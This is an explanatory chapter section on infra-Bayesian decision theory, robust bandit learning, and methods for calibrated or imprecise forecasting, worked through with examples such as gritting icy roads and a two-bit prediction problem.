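Any worst-case assumption in the classifiers, agents and language models of the last four sections came from their training. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, proposed building one into how an agent reasons. Their theory, infra-Bayesianism, also lets the two-bit agent look at X without abandoning her plan.

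An ordinary Bayesian agent can rely on its conclusions only if one of its hypotheses is true, or close to it. As Diffractor and Vanessa explain in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, this condition fails when the environment is the whole world, because the world contains the agent and perhaps other agents that are more complex. No hypothesis the agent could compute would describe such a world exactly. But the world may have simple properties, such as every other bit in a sequence being 0. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a set of distributions, which fixes one such property and leaves everything else open.

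The agent judges a policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. Kosoy and Appel call whatever picks that distribution "Murphy". If nothing is really working against the agent, it will do better than this worst-case value.

The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis, then averages the results using prior weights. Suppose a policy guarantees a value of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.3 under another, and the agent gives each hypothesis a weight of 1/2. The agent then values the policy at 0.6, whereas a single worst case over both hypotheses would give 0.3.

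### A measure and a constant

The theory's basic object is a pair (λμ, b), in which μ is a probability distribution over everything that could happen, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant. An ordinary distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the value of a utility function f under such a pair as λ times its expectation, plus b. The agent's state is a set of pairs, and a policy is worth the lowest value that any of them gives it. After an observation, the agent changes every pair:

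$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big)$$

L is 1 for outcomes that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the utility that the agent's plan earns. The update restricts the measure to the outcomes that fit and adds to the constant the utility that the agent expected from the branches that did not occur. The agent then rescales the set so that a utility of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a utility of 1 everywhere is worth 1. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences.

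This update keeps the original plan optimal because the measure and the constant together still give the expected utility of a whole plan, including what the agent would have done on the other branch. If a different action now had a better worst case, a plan containing that action would have been better than the original from the start. Rescaling subtracts the same number from every option's value and divides by the same positive number, so it can't change their order.

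Diffractor and Vanessa use a coin example to show why the agent needs the constant. The agent sees how a fair coin landed, then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" has the best worst-case expected reward, 0.5, among plans that don't randomise.

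Now the coin lands heads. This result had the same probability in both environments, and each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so conditioning alone gives the agent no reason to prefer "tails". But its plan for tails had contributed 0.5 in the first environment and only 0.25 in the second. When the agent includes these constants, saying "tails" guarantees 0.5, compared with only 0.25 for "heads".

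### The two-bit problem again

Suppose the two-bit agent scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. She plans to predict 1 whatever X is, which guarantees an expected score of 2/3, and then sees that X is 0. The table shows her calculation before rescaling for three distributions in her set.

| How X relates to Y | Measure left on Y = 1 | Measure left on Y = 0 | Constant | Value of predicting 1 | Value of predicting 0 |
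|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Opposite | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Unrelated fair coin | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Predicting 1 is worth 2/3 under every distribution in the set. Predicting 0 could be worth nothing, and tossing a coin could be worth as little as 1/3. She therefore predicts 1, and by the same calculation she would predict 1 after seeing X = 1. If X is a copy, her prediction will fail, but the constant includes the value of the success she would have had if X had been 1.

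She no longer has a reason to pay to avoid seeing X. She also keeps her knowledge that Y equals 1 with probability 2/3, which she would have lost by making her set rectangular.

### Why the updated state is not a belief

Predicting Y = 1 scores 1 if Y is 1 and 0 otherwise, so under an ordinary set of distributions its value is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives to Y = 1. This value was 2/3 before she saw X, but it is 1 after she sees X = 0 and rescales.

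This happens because the worst case for every option is now that X is the opposite of Y, and all the remaining measure in that row is on Y = 1. If she sees X = 1 instead, the worst case is that X is a copy of Y, and predicting 1 is again worth 1. Anyone who read these values as probabilities would conclude that she becomes certain of Y = 1 whatever she observes. Judy Benjamin's credence also drifted in a direction she could foresee, but only from 0.5 to 0.533.

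The value also depends on her plans and the scoring rules, even if she starts with the same set of distributions and makes the same observation. Suppose she had foolishly planned to predict 0 if X was 1. After seeing X = 0, she would also predict 0, since this guarantees an overall score of 1/3, while predicting 1 might make her wrong on both branches. Her value for Y = 1, read as a probability, would be 0. If the rules had instead given her a full point automatically whenever X was 1, that value would be 2/3.

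In Siniscalchi's terms, Kosoy and Appel give up the requirement that an agent's choices depend only on what can still happen. That is a reasonable tradeoff for an agent that only has to act. But two such agents can't pool their knowledge by comparing their updated states unless they also compare their utilities and their plans for events that never happened.

The agent can still forecast well if forecasting is her task. Under the Brier score, her best plan is to report 2/3 whatever X is, and she still follows that plan after the infra-Bayesian update, whereas conditioning each distribution moved her report to 1/2. The problem arises when someone takes a state she updated for one task and uses it as a forecast for another.

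### A first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for simple problems in which the agent's actions don't change its situation. When they gave it a single pair containing an ordinary prior, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

They then tested it on a choice between two arms of a slot machine. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepared for the worse case, while the Bayesian agents started with a definite probability.

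When 99 percent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent whose prior put the figure at 1 percent had a median regret of 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. The experiment is therefore evidence that the infra-Bayesian approach protects against a badly wrong prior, but not that it is better in general.

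When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The better arm earns 0.4 more per pull in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 pulls of the worse arm. The agent acted as if the trap were there, and by avoiding the better arm it also avoided the evidence that could have corrected it.

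### The monotonicity principle

Kosoy and Appel extended their theory in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe without giving the agent a special place in it. Its loss depends on which computations the universe runs, including those that make up someone's experiences.

In the original version, running more computations can never increase the agent's loss. This awkward consequence is called the monotonicity principle. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent can't regard either experience as worse than having neither, or having both as worse than having only one. Kosoy acknowledges that under this principle the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and creating an additional, separate world can never be bad overall.

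The principle comes from combining the worst-case rule with ignorance about which programs are running. An agent can discover that the universe runs a certain program, but it can hardly become confident that the program is running nowhere. The original hypotheses therefore always allow that every computation is running somewhere.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* illustrates what this could mean with an agent that can create a person and torture him for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. In the worst case, unobserved parts of the universe already contain a vast number of identical tortured people but no copies of the child enjoying the ice cream. The critic also assumes that each further copy of the same suffering adds less badness than the one before. If badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, the one after the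 first billion adds only about 1/63,000 as much as the first. With enough hidden copies, the value of the ice cream outweighs the badness added by the torture.

The agent therefore acts as if unobserved places are full of whatever it dislikes and empty of whatever it likes, so its implied beliefs about the same places depend on its values. A Bayesian might also think the universe contains many copies of both events, but would have no reason to expect more copies of the torture.

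The critic concedes that the argument fails if every copy counts equally, although physicalism relies on a strong form of the assumption that copies add little. Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesianism alone doesn't imply the principle, which also requires hypotheses that allow anything to be running somewhere. Physicalism uses such hypotheses for mathematical properties that she thinks may matter for learning, though she doesn't know whether they are necessary. She added that she was proposing research directions, not calling for anyone to build a powerful AI on these assumptions. About a year after publishing her work, she had reviewed it herself and called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to physicalism. Every solution she knew, she wrote, required accepting something philosophically strange.

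A 2025 post, *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism*, removes the principle by changing how physical hypotheses determine which computations are running. The new construction starts from the possibilities in which the fewest computations run, given the physics, so the agent doesn't have to allow for hidden copies of everything. This answers the torture example as long as the agent's physical hypotheses give no reason to expect such copies. The change doesn't make it easier to learn that a program is not running.

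### What an infra-Bayesian agent can learn

Recent work has asked how quickly an agent can learn which hypothesis is true. In a robust bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an arm x, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis h* allows for that arm, and the agent sees an outcome y and earns a reward r. Its regret after T rounds is

$$R_T=T\,V^*-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\Big],\qquad V^*=\max_x\ \min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb{E}_{P}[r(x,y)]$$

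This notion of regret compares the agent with the best guarantee available to someone who knew h*, which is a lower standard than the best result obtainable. Suppose the agent knows only that arm 1 pays 1 with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and that arm 2 pays 1 with probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The best guarantee is 0.4, from arm 2. An agent that always pulls arm 2 therefore has no regret in this sense, even if arm 1 pays 70 percent of the time for years and arm 2 pays only 40 percent of the time.

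The agent can do better if it also considers narrower hypotheses. If it considers the hypothesis that arm 1 pays at least 60 percent of the time, and this is true, then it must earn nearly 0.6 per round on average to have low regret. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) defend the lower standard by noting that in some robust decision processes, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

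Appel and Kosoy give a general condition for when learning is possible and prove regret bounds for two kinds of problem. For robust linear bandits, Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) had already shown that an agent can keep regret roughly proportional to √T, where T is the number of rounds. Appel and Kosoy made the bound proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis space instead of its square. For robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, they prove a bound of √(H²S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3), which is 10,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T.

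Their learning algorithm works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts don't fit it. One further bettor profits when the forecasts overestimate the reward. This bettor is needed because a forecast can fit a true hypothesis and still be too high. If the hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7, and the arm always pays 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 fits the hypothesis but overestimates the reward. A forecast that stayed at 0.7 would also fit the hypothesis, and no bettor would correct it, even though it is too low. The guarantees therefore protect the agent's reward without ensuring that its forecasts are calibrated.

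Appel and Kosoy's algorithms may take an impractical amount of computation. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm whose regret grows with √T, again up to logarithmic factors, for linear problems in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball. The learner starts with a narrow estimate of the outcomes that each arm allows, so the arms look safer than they may be. It plays the arm with the best worst case, taking into account how far each outcome lies outside its estimate, and widens the estimate when the average outcome doesn't fit. It is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what will happen under that hypothesis. It may never discover outcomes that the adversary could choose but doesn't, and it loses nothing as a result.

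Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as having the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball. Even an agent that knows the true hypothesis then has no known fast way to find the best arm in every case. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning to choose well is still computationally hard.

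## Keeping the forecast separate from the cautious decision

An infra-Bayesian agent keeps to its plan, but the state it has updated for one task is a poor forecast for another. A simpler remedy is to separate forecasting from caution. The developer trains the forecaster on average rather than worst-case loss, using a proper scoring rule. Whoever acts on the forecast then adds the caution, either in the losses they assign to different errors or by using a worst-case rule.

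Verma and colleagues restate two results that make this separation attractive. First, a forecaster that minimises average proper loss and is free to report anything will report the true probability for each input. Second, if the forecasts are calibrated, acting as if they were true gives a person the lowest average loss of any rule based on the forecasts alone, whatever losses that person assigns.

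### An 8 percent chance of ice

Suppose a forecaster gives an 8 percent chance of ice, and the highways department must decide whether to grit the road. Gritting a dry road wastes 1 unit, and leaving an icy road untreated costs 30. The expected loss is 0.92 × 1 = 0.92 with grit and 0.08 × 30 = 2.40 without. The department therefore grits, although it believes the road will probably be dry. It should do so whenever

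$$p>\frac{C_{\text{wasted grit}}}{C_{\text{wasted grit}}+C_{\text{untreated ice}}}=\frac{1}{31}\approx 0.032$$

A bus company reads the same forecast. It loses 1 if it cancels the service and the road is dry, and 5 if it runs the service and the road is icy. Its expected loss is 0.92 if it cancels and 0.40 if it runs, so it runs the service.

Suppose the forecaster had tried to be careful by publishing 0.30, the top of the driver's ambiguity set. The department would still have gritted. The bus company would have compared an expected loss of 0.70 from cancelling with 1.50 from running, and cancelled. Its true expected loss would have been 0.92 instead of 0.40, because the forecast included caution that the company's own losses didn't justify.

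The company may also doubt the forecast. If it thinks the true probability could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.20, its highest expected loss is 1.00 if it runs and 0.98 if it cancels. A company that follows the worst-case rule and can't randomise will cancel. But the published forecast is still 0.08, and anyone can check whether ice forms on about eight in a hundred such mornings.

### Acting on forecasts that are only partly calibrated

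Full calibration is hard to achieve when the outcome has many dimensions, because the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with their number. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, ask what a cautious decision-maker should do with a forecaster that passes only some tests of calibration. Each test uses a function h of the forecast f(X), and the forecaster passes if

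$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(f(X))\,(Y-f(X))\big]=0$$

where Y is the outcome. A forecaster that passes every such test is fully calibrated. Otherwise, the decision-maker considers every way in which the true frequencies could differ from the forecasts without failing the tests, and picks the policy with the best worst-case expected utility. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this policy always acts as if some adjusted forecast were true. The worst-case rule still has an implied belief, but it affects only the decision, and the published forecast stays the same.

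Often the decision-maker can act on the forecast without adjusting for caution. A forecaster is "decision calibrated" if, for every action, the average forecast matches the average outcome across the cases where the forecast recommends that action. Acting as if its forecasts were true is then the best worst-case policy. The expected utility of that policy depends only on the average outcome among the cases where it takes each action. Decision calibration fixes those averages, so an adversary who must keep the forecaster calibrated can't lower the expected utility.

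For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 0.05 probability of ice on half of all mornings and 0.11 on the other half, but ice actually forms on 11 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second. These forecasts are badly calibrated. But the department grits and the bus company runs on all of these mornings, and the average forecast and the overall frequency of ice are both 0.08, so both users can safely trust the forecaster. A school that closes when the forecast exceeds 0.08 can't trust it, because the school would close on the mornings when ice is less likely and open on the mornings when it is more likely. A developer can make one forecaster decision calibrated for many users at once, but must know what decisions they face.

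Kiyani and colleagues also tested a weaker guarantee, which many neural networks get automatically from training on squared error. In a bicycle-hire task, a policy that acted as if the forecasts were correct earned an average utility of 0.474 on ordinary test data, and the cautious policy earned 0.463. When the researchers altered the outcomes to hurt the first policy as much as the guarantee allowed, it earned 0.393 and the cautious policy earned 0.412. A house-price task showed a similar pattern. Caution therefore lowered utility only slightly on ordinary data, but its advantage appeared in a simulated worst case. The theory assumes a finite list of actions and a decision-maker who cares only about expected utility, and its main results require the tests to hold exactly wherever people use the forecasts.

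### Where the separation fails

A forecaster trained on average loss may be wrong where it has little data. Suppose that on one in a hundred of the mornings with a forecast of 0.08, freezing rain has raised the true probability of ice to 0.60. The training data contain too few such mornings for the forecaster to learn the difference. The mistake accounts for only 0.009 of an average log loss of about 0.29, so training does little to correct it. Ice follows a forecast of 0.08 about 8.5 percent of the time, so an ordinary calibration check would probably miss the mistake too. On those freezing-rain mornings, the bus company expects to lose 0.40 by running, but its true expected loss is 3.00.

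Worst-case training gives more weight to such cases if the developer can identify them. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, measured the difference with simple models that predict from census data whether an American has a job, treating the 50 states as groups. In one test, the penalty for wrongly predicting a job was nine times the penalty for wrongly predicting no job. The separated approach, which trains with ordinary log loss and then chooses the best action for these penalties, had an average loss of 0.0709 in the worst state. Group DRO with log loss reduced this to 0.0632, and group DRO with a loss designed for these penalties reduced it to 0.0579. When the penalties were reversed, the gap was smaller: 0.0487 for the separated approach and 0.0463 for group DRO with the specially designed loss.

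The choice of loss matters partly because a simple model has to be inaccurate somewhere, and the decision determines where those errors do least harm. Separating the forecast from the decision therefore works best when the forecaster is flexible and has plenty of data.

An agent trained end to end, such as a driving policy or a chat model, does not produce a forecast separate from its decisions. A developer could train it to produce one, but its actions might not depend on that forecast. In the medical tests by Yamin and colleagues, the models' decisions contained information about the illness that their stated probabilities lacked. For such an agent, the developer has to correct the training itself, as SAMPLR does by drawing hidden features from their true posterior.

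### Smaller ambiguity sets, learned from data

A developer who needs to train against a worst case can at least limit how far it departs from the data. The forecaster who allowed for an error of 0.4 reported 0.5 for almost any frequency she observed. When she allowed for an error of 0.1, her report moved only 0.1 from the observed frequency.

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, start from contamination, in which a share ε of the probability may follow any distribution at all. If losses have no upper limit, the worst case is then infinite for every decision and gives no guidance. Chen and colleagues therefore confine the contamination to a bounded region, the bulk, which they learn from data. For a decision x with loss f_x, the worst expected loss becomes

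$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_c}[f_x(\xi)]+\varepsilon\sup_{\xi\in\Xi_0}f_x(\xi)$$

Here ξ is the outcome, Ξ₀ is the bulk, and P_c is a distribution estimated from the data and restricted to the bulk. If the average loss is 10 and the largest loss within the bulk is 100, 5 percent contamination gives 14.5.

The method uses part of the data to choose the shape of a region meant to hold the bulk of the probability, such as an ellipsoid around the average. It then enlarges the region until it contains enough of the remaining data, with a margin for chance. With 1,000 remaining observations and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a region must contain 94.3 percent of them to be certified as holding at least 90 percent of the true probability. With only 100 observations, the margin is 13.6 points, so no region can be certified because it would have to contain more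 than 100 percent of them.

If the estimated probability of ice is 0.08 and ε is 0.05, the ambiguity set contains probabilities from 0.076 to 0.126. Using the worst case to make a decision can therefore overstate the chance of ice by at most 0.046, and the department still grits the roads while the bus company still runs its buses.

The estimated distribution can be the observed data, a fitted model or a Bayesian posterior predictive, which averages a model's predictions over the posterior. Chen and colleagues credit the use of the posterior predictive to Dellaporta and co-authors. The posterior predictive brings prior knowledge into the set and makes the central forecast less certain when data are scarce.

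In tests on stock ordering, house prices and text classification, the new sets gave better results than standard DRO methods on shifted or contaminated data, and the problems took less time to solve. But the developer still has to choose ε, and the certificate covers only the distribution that produced the training data. Outcomes outside the bulk need a separate bound, which assumes that extreme losses are not too large on average. A developer who wanted a worst case because of rare disasters may find that protection against them depends on this assumption.

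### Discarding distributions that predicted badly

Evidence can also shrink the set. The learning rule suggested earlier as a cure for belief inertia, called alpha-cut updating, discards distributions that gave the data a very low probability. *In all LikelihoodS* (2023) sets the cut-off at a fraction α of the highest probability that any prior in the set gave the data. As α approaches 0, this becomes ordinary conditioning of the whole set. When α is 1, the agent keeps only the distributions that predicted the data best, which *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) calls the maximum likelihood rule.

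Cattaneo proposed the cut in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities* because, under the usual rules, a tiny change in the starting set can greatly change the result. In *Continuous updating rules for imprecise probabilities*, he traces these jumps to distributions that the data almost contradict. In the example of the coin that was either type A or type B, the lowest probability of type A after ten heads was 0.86 if the starting range began at 1 in 10,000, but 0 if it began at 0. With a cut at α = 0.1, the lowest probability is the same in both cases.

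The cut helps less with dilation. In the two-bit problem, the distribution that best predicts X = 0 makes X always 0. If X is a copy of Y, the probability of seeing a 0 is 1/3, so a cut at 0.1 keeps that hypothesis and the agent still tosses a coin. α must be above 2/3 for the lowest probability of Y = 1 to rise above one half, so that she keeps to her plan of predicting 1. At α = 0.9, the probability of Y = 1 ranges from 0.63 to 0.74. She then makes the right prediction, but only by discarding a hypothesis because of a single observation that was hardly surprising under it.

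No evidence determines the right value of α, and *In all LikelihoodS* reports finding no guarantees for rules of this kind. In 2025, Radzvilas compared the alpha cut with ordinary updating of sets and another alternative, and found that the alpha cut has problems with ambiguity, coherence and performance.

### Reporting a range

A forecaster who can't choose between 0.05 and 0.15 could report the whole range and let each user decide how cautious to be. Whether the probability was 0.05 or 0.15, the department would grit the roads and the bus company would run its buses. But it is hard to give the forecaster a reason to report the range honestly.

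In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise forecasts. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), Singh, Chau and Muandet derive a version of this result from a simple definition of honesty. They require an honest report to have an expected loss no higher than any other report's under every probability the forecaster allows, and lower under at least one.

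She might believe the range from 0.05 to 0.15 or the narrower range from 0.07 to 0.10. If she believes the wide range, the wide report must do at least as well as the narrow one at every probability in that range, including all those from 0.07 to 0.10. If she believes the narrow range, the narrow report must do strictly better at one of the probabilities from 0.07 to 0.10, and no score can meet both requirements.

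In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the theorem to argue that James Joyce cannot keep two of his views together. Joyce defended imprecise credences against White's painted coin objection, and he also holds that credences are rational because of how close they are to the truth.

*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, shows how to recover the range from ordinary scores. Three of its five authors proved the original theorem. The forecaster gives single numbers under an ordinary proper score, and the paper compares decision rules for choosing them. Under Levi's E-admissibility, a forecast is permissible if it is best under some distribution in her set. The permissible forecasts are then exactly the probabilities she allows, so someone who knows all of them knows her set.

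Schervish and colleagues show that a forecaster who follows the worst-case rule always reports only one number from her range, the one closest to the forecast whose loss is the same whatever happens. That forecast is 0.5 for the Brier score and about 0.577 for another proper score they construct, so a forecaster whose range runs from 0.3 to 0.8 would report 0.5 under the first and about 0.577 under the second.

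Singh and colleagues instead involve the person who will use the forecast. Suppose the department acts on a weighted average of the two ends of the forecaster's range and pays her a share of the benefit from its decisions. If she knew that the weights would be equal, she could report only the midpoint, 0.10, and earn just as much. So the department tells her only that it will draw the weights at random after she reports. Misreporting either end would then lead to a worse decision for some weights, so her single best strategy is to report her range honestly. This works only if the decision is fine-grained enough to change with the forecast, such as how much salt to spread. She must also judge her own prospects by the weights the department draws, which means adopting the department's way of resolving her indecision.

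Fröhlich and Williamson accept a weaker guarantee. In their scheme, a user applies the worst-case rule to the reported set, and the forecaster's score is the loss from the resulting action. They judge a report by its highest expected loss over the distributions that actually produce the data. Reporting exactly those distributions never does worse than any other fixed report. A single distribution may do equally well for a given decision, but every genuinely different report does strictly worse than the true set for some decision. Reporting a set is therefore most useful when the forecaster doesn't know which decisions her users will face.

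Fröhlich and Williamson also define calibration for sets of distributions by analogy with insurance. A forecast implies how much its user should expect to lose, and an insurer could charge that amount as a premium. The forecast is calibrated if, in the worst case, the premiums exactly cover the losses. They prove that the forecast with the lowest worst-case loss can imply a premium that is too low, whereas the set of all conditioned distributions implies the correct premium.

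They tested this on the census data by fitting one model per state and reporting all 50 forecasts for each person as a set. The set almost never understated the losses, while the other models sometimes did so by a wide margin. But in three of the four weightings of the two errors, acting on the set produced the highest worst-state loss of any method on the test data. When wrongly predicting no job was weighted 7/3 as heavily as wrongly predicting a job, that loss was 0.127, compared with 0.112 for ordinary training. This is probably because the user takes a separate worst case for each person, although no single state is the worst for everybody. The two-bit agent made the same mistake when she feared a copy after 0 and its opposite after 1.

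### Making calibration the target of the worst case

A worst-case objective can also produce calibrated forecasts if the adversary is trying to make them miscalibrated. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a weather forecaster can become calibrated in the long run even if an adversary chooses the weather.

The forecaster has to randomise. If she didn't, the adversary could make it rain whenever her forecast was below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise, and every forecast would be wrong by at least 0.5. Randomising only helps if the adversary chooses the weather before he sees today's forecast, though he may know her method and her past forecasts.

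Sergiu Hart found a short proof that uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. The forecaster chooses among multiples of 0.01, and her loss is her calibration error over a long fixed period. If the adversary had to reveal his strategy first, she could work out the probability of rain each day and report the nearest multiple, and her error would be small. The minimax theorem then implies that she has a randomised strategy that guarantees an equally small expected error whatever the adversary does. Because her loss is the gap between forecasts and frequencies, preparing for the worst case doesn't push her forecasts towards 1/2 or towards disaster.

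Defensive forecasting, which Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced in 2005, achieves something similar without randomising. The forecaster imagines a gambler who bets against her forecasts and would grow rich if they were miscalibrated. In one version, the gambler's stake on day n is

$$S_n(p)=\sum_{i<n}K(p,p_i)\,(y_i-p_i)$$

where p is the forecast she is considering, pᵢ and yᵢ are the past forecasts and outcomes, and K is larger when two forecasts are closer. The stake is positive if the event has been more common than she said after similar forecasts, and negative if it has been rarer. She picks a forecast at which the stake is zero, so the gambler cannot win. For example, if ice has been too common after forecasts near 0.05 and too rare after forecasts near 0.15, the stake changes sign somewhere in between, perhaps at 0.08. If the stake is positive everywhere she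 reports 1, and if it is negative everywhere she reports 0, and again the gambler can't gain. In Appel and Kosoy's prediction market, no bettor corrected a forecast of reward that was too low, but this gambler bets against errors in both directions.

The method avoids the adversary's trick because the stake varies smoothly with the forecast, but this means it guarantees calibration only on average over nearby forecasts. The forecaster must also learn the outcome after each forecast, and the guarantee applies to long sequences, so the method is of little use for a disaster that may happen once. Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts useful, since a forecaster could achieve it by always stating the event's overall frequency. Forecasts can be held to additional tests, and Kiyani and colleagues point to methods that pass chosen sets of them even against an adversary. A developer could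 use such methods to make forecasts reliable for the decisions that people will base on them, and let those people decide how cautious to be.
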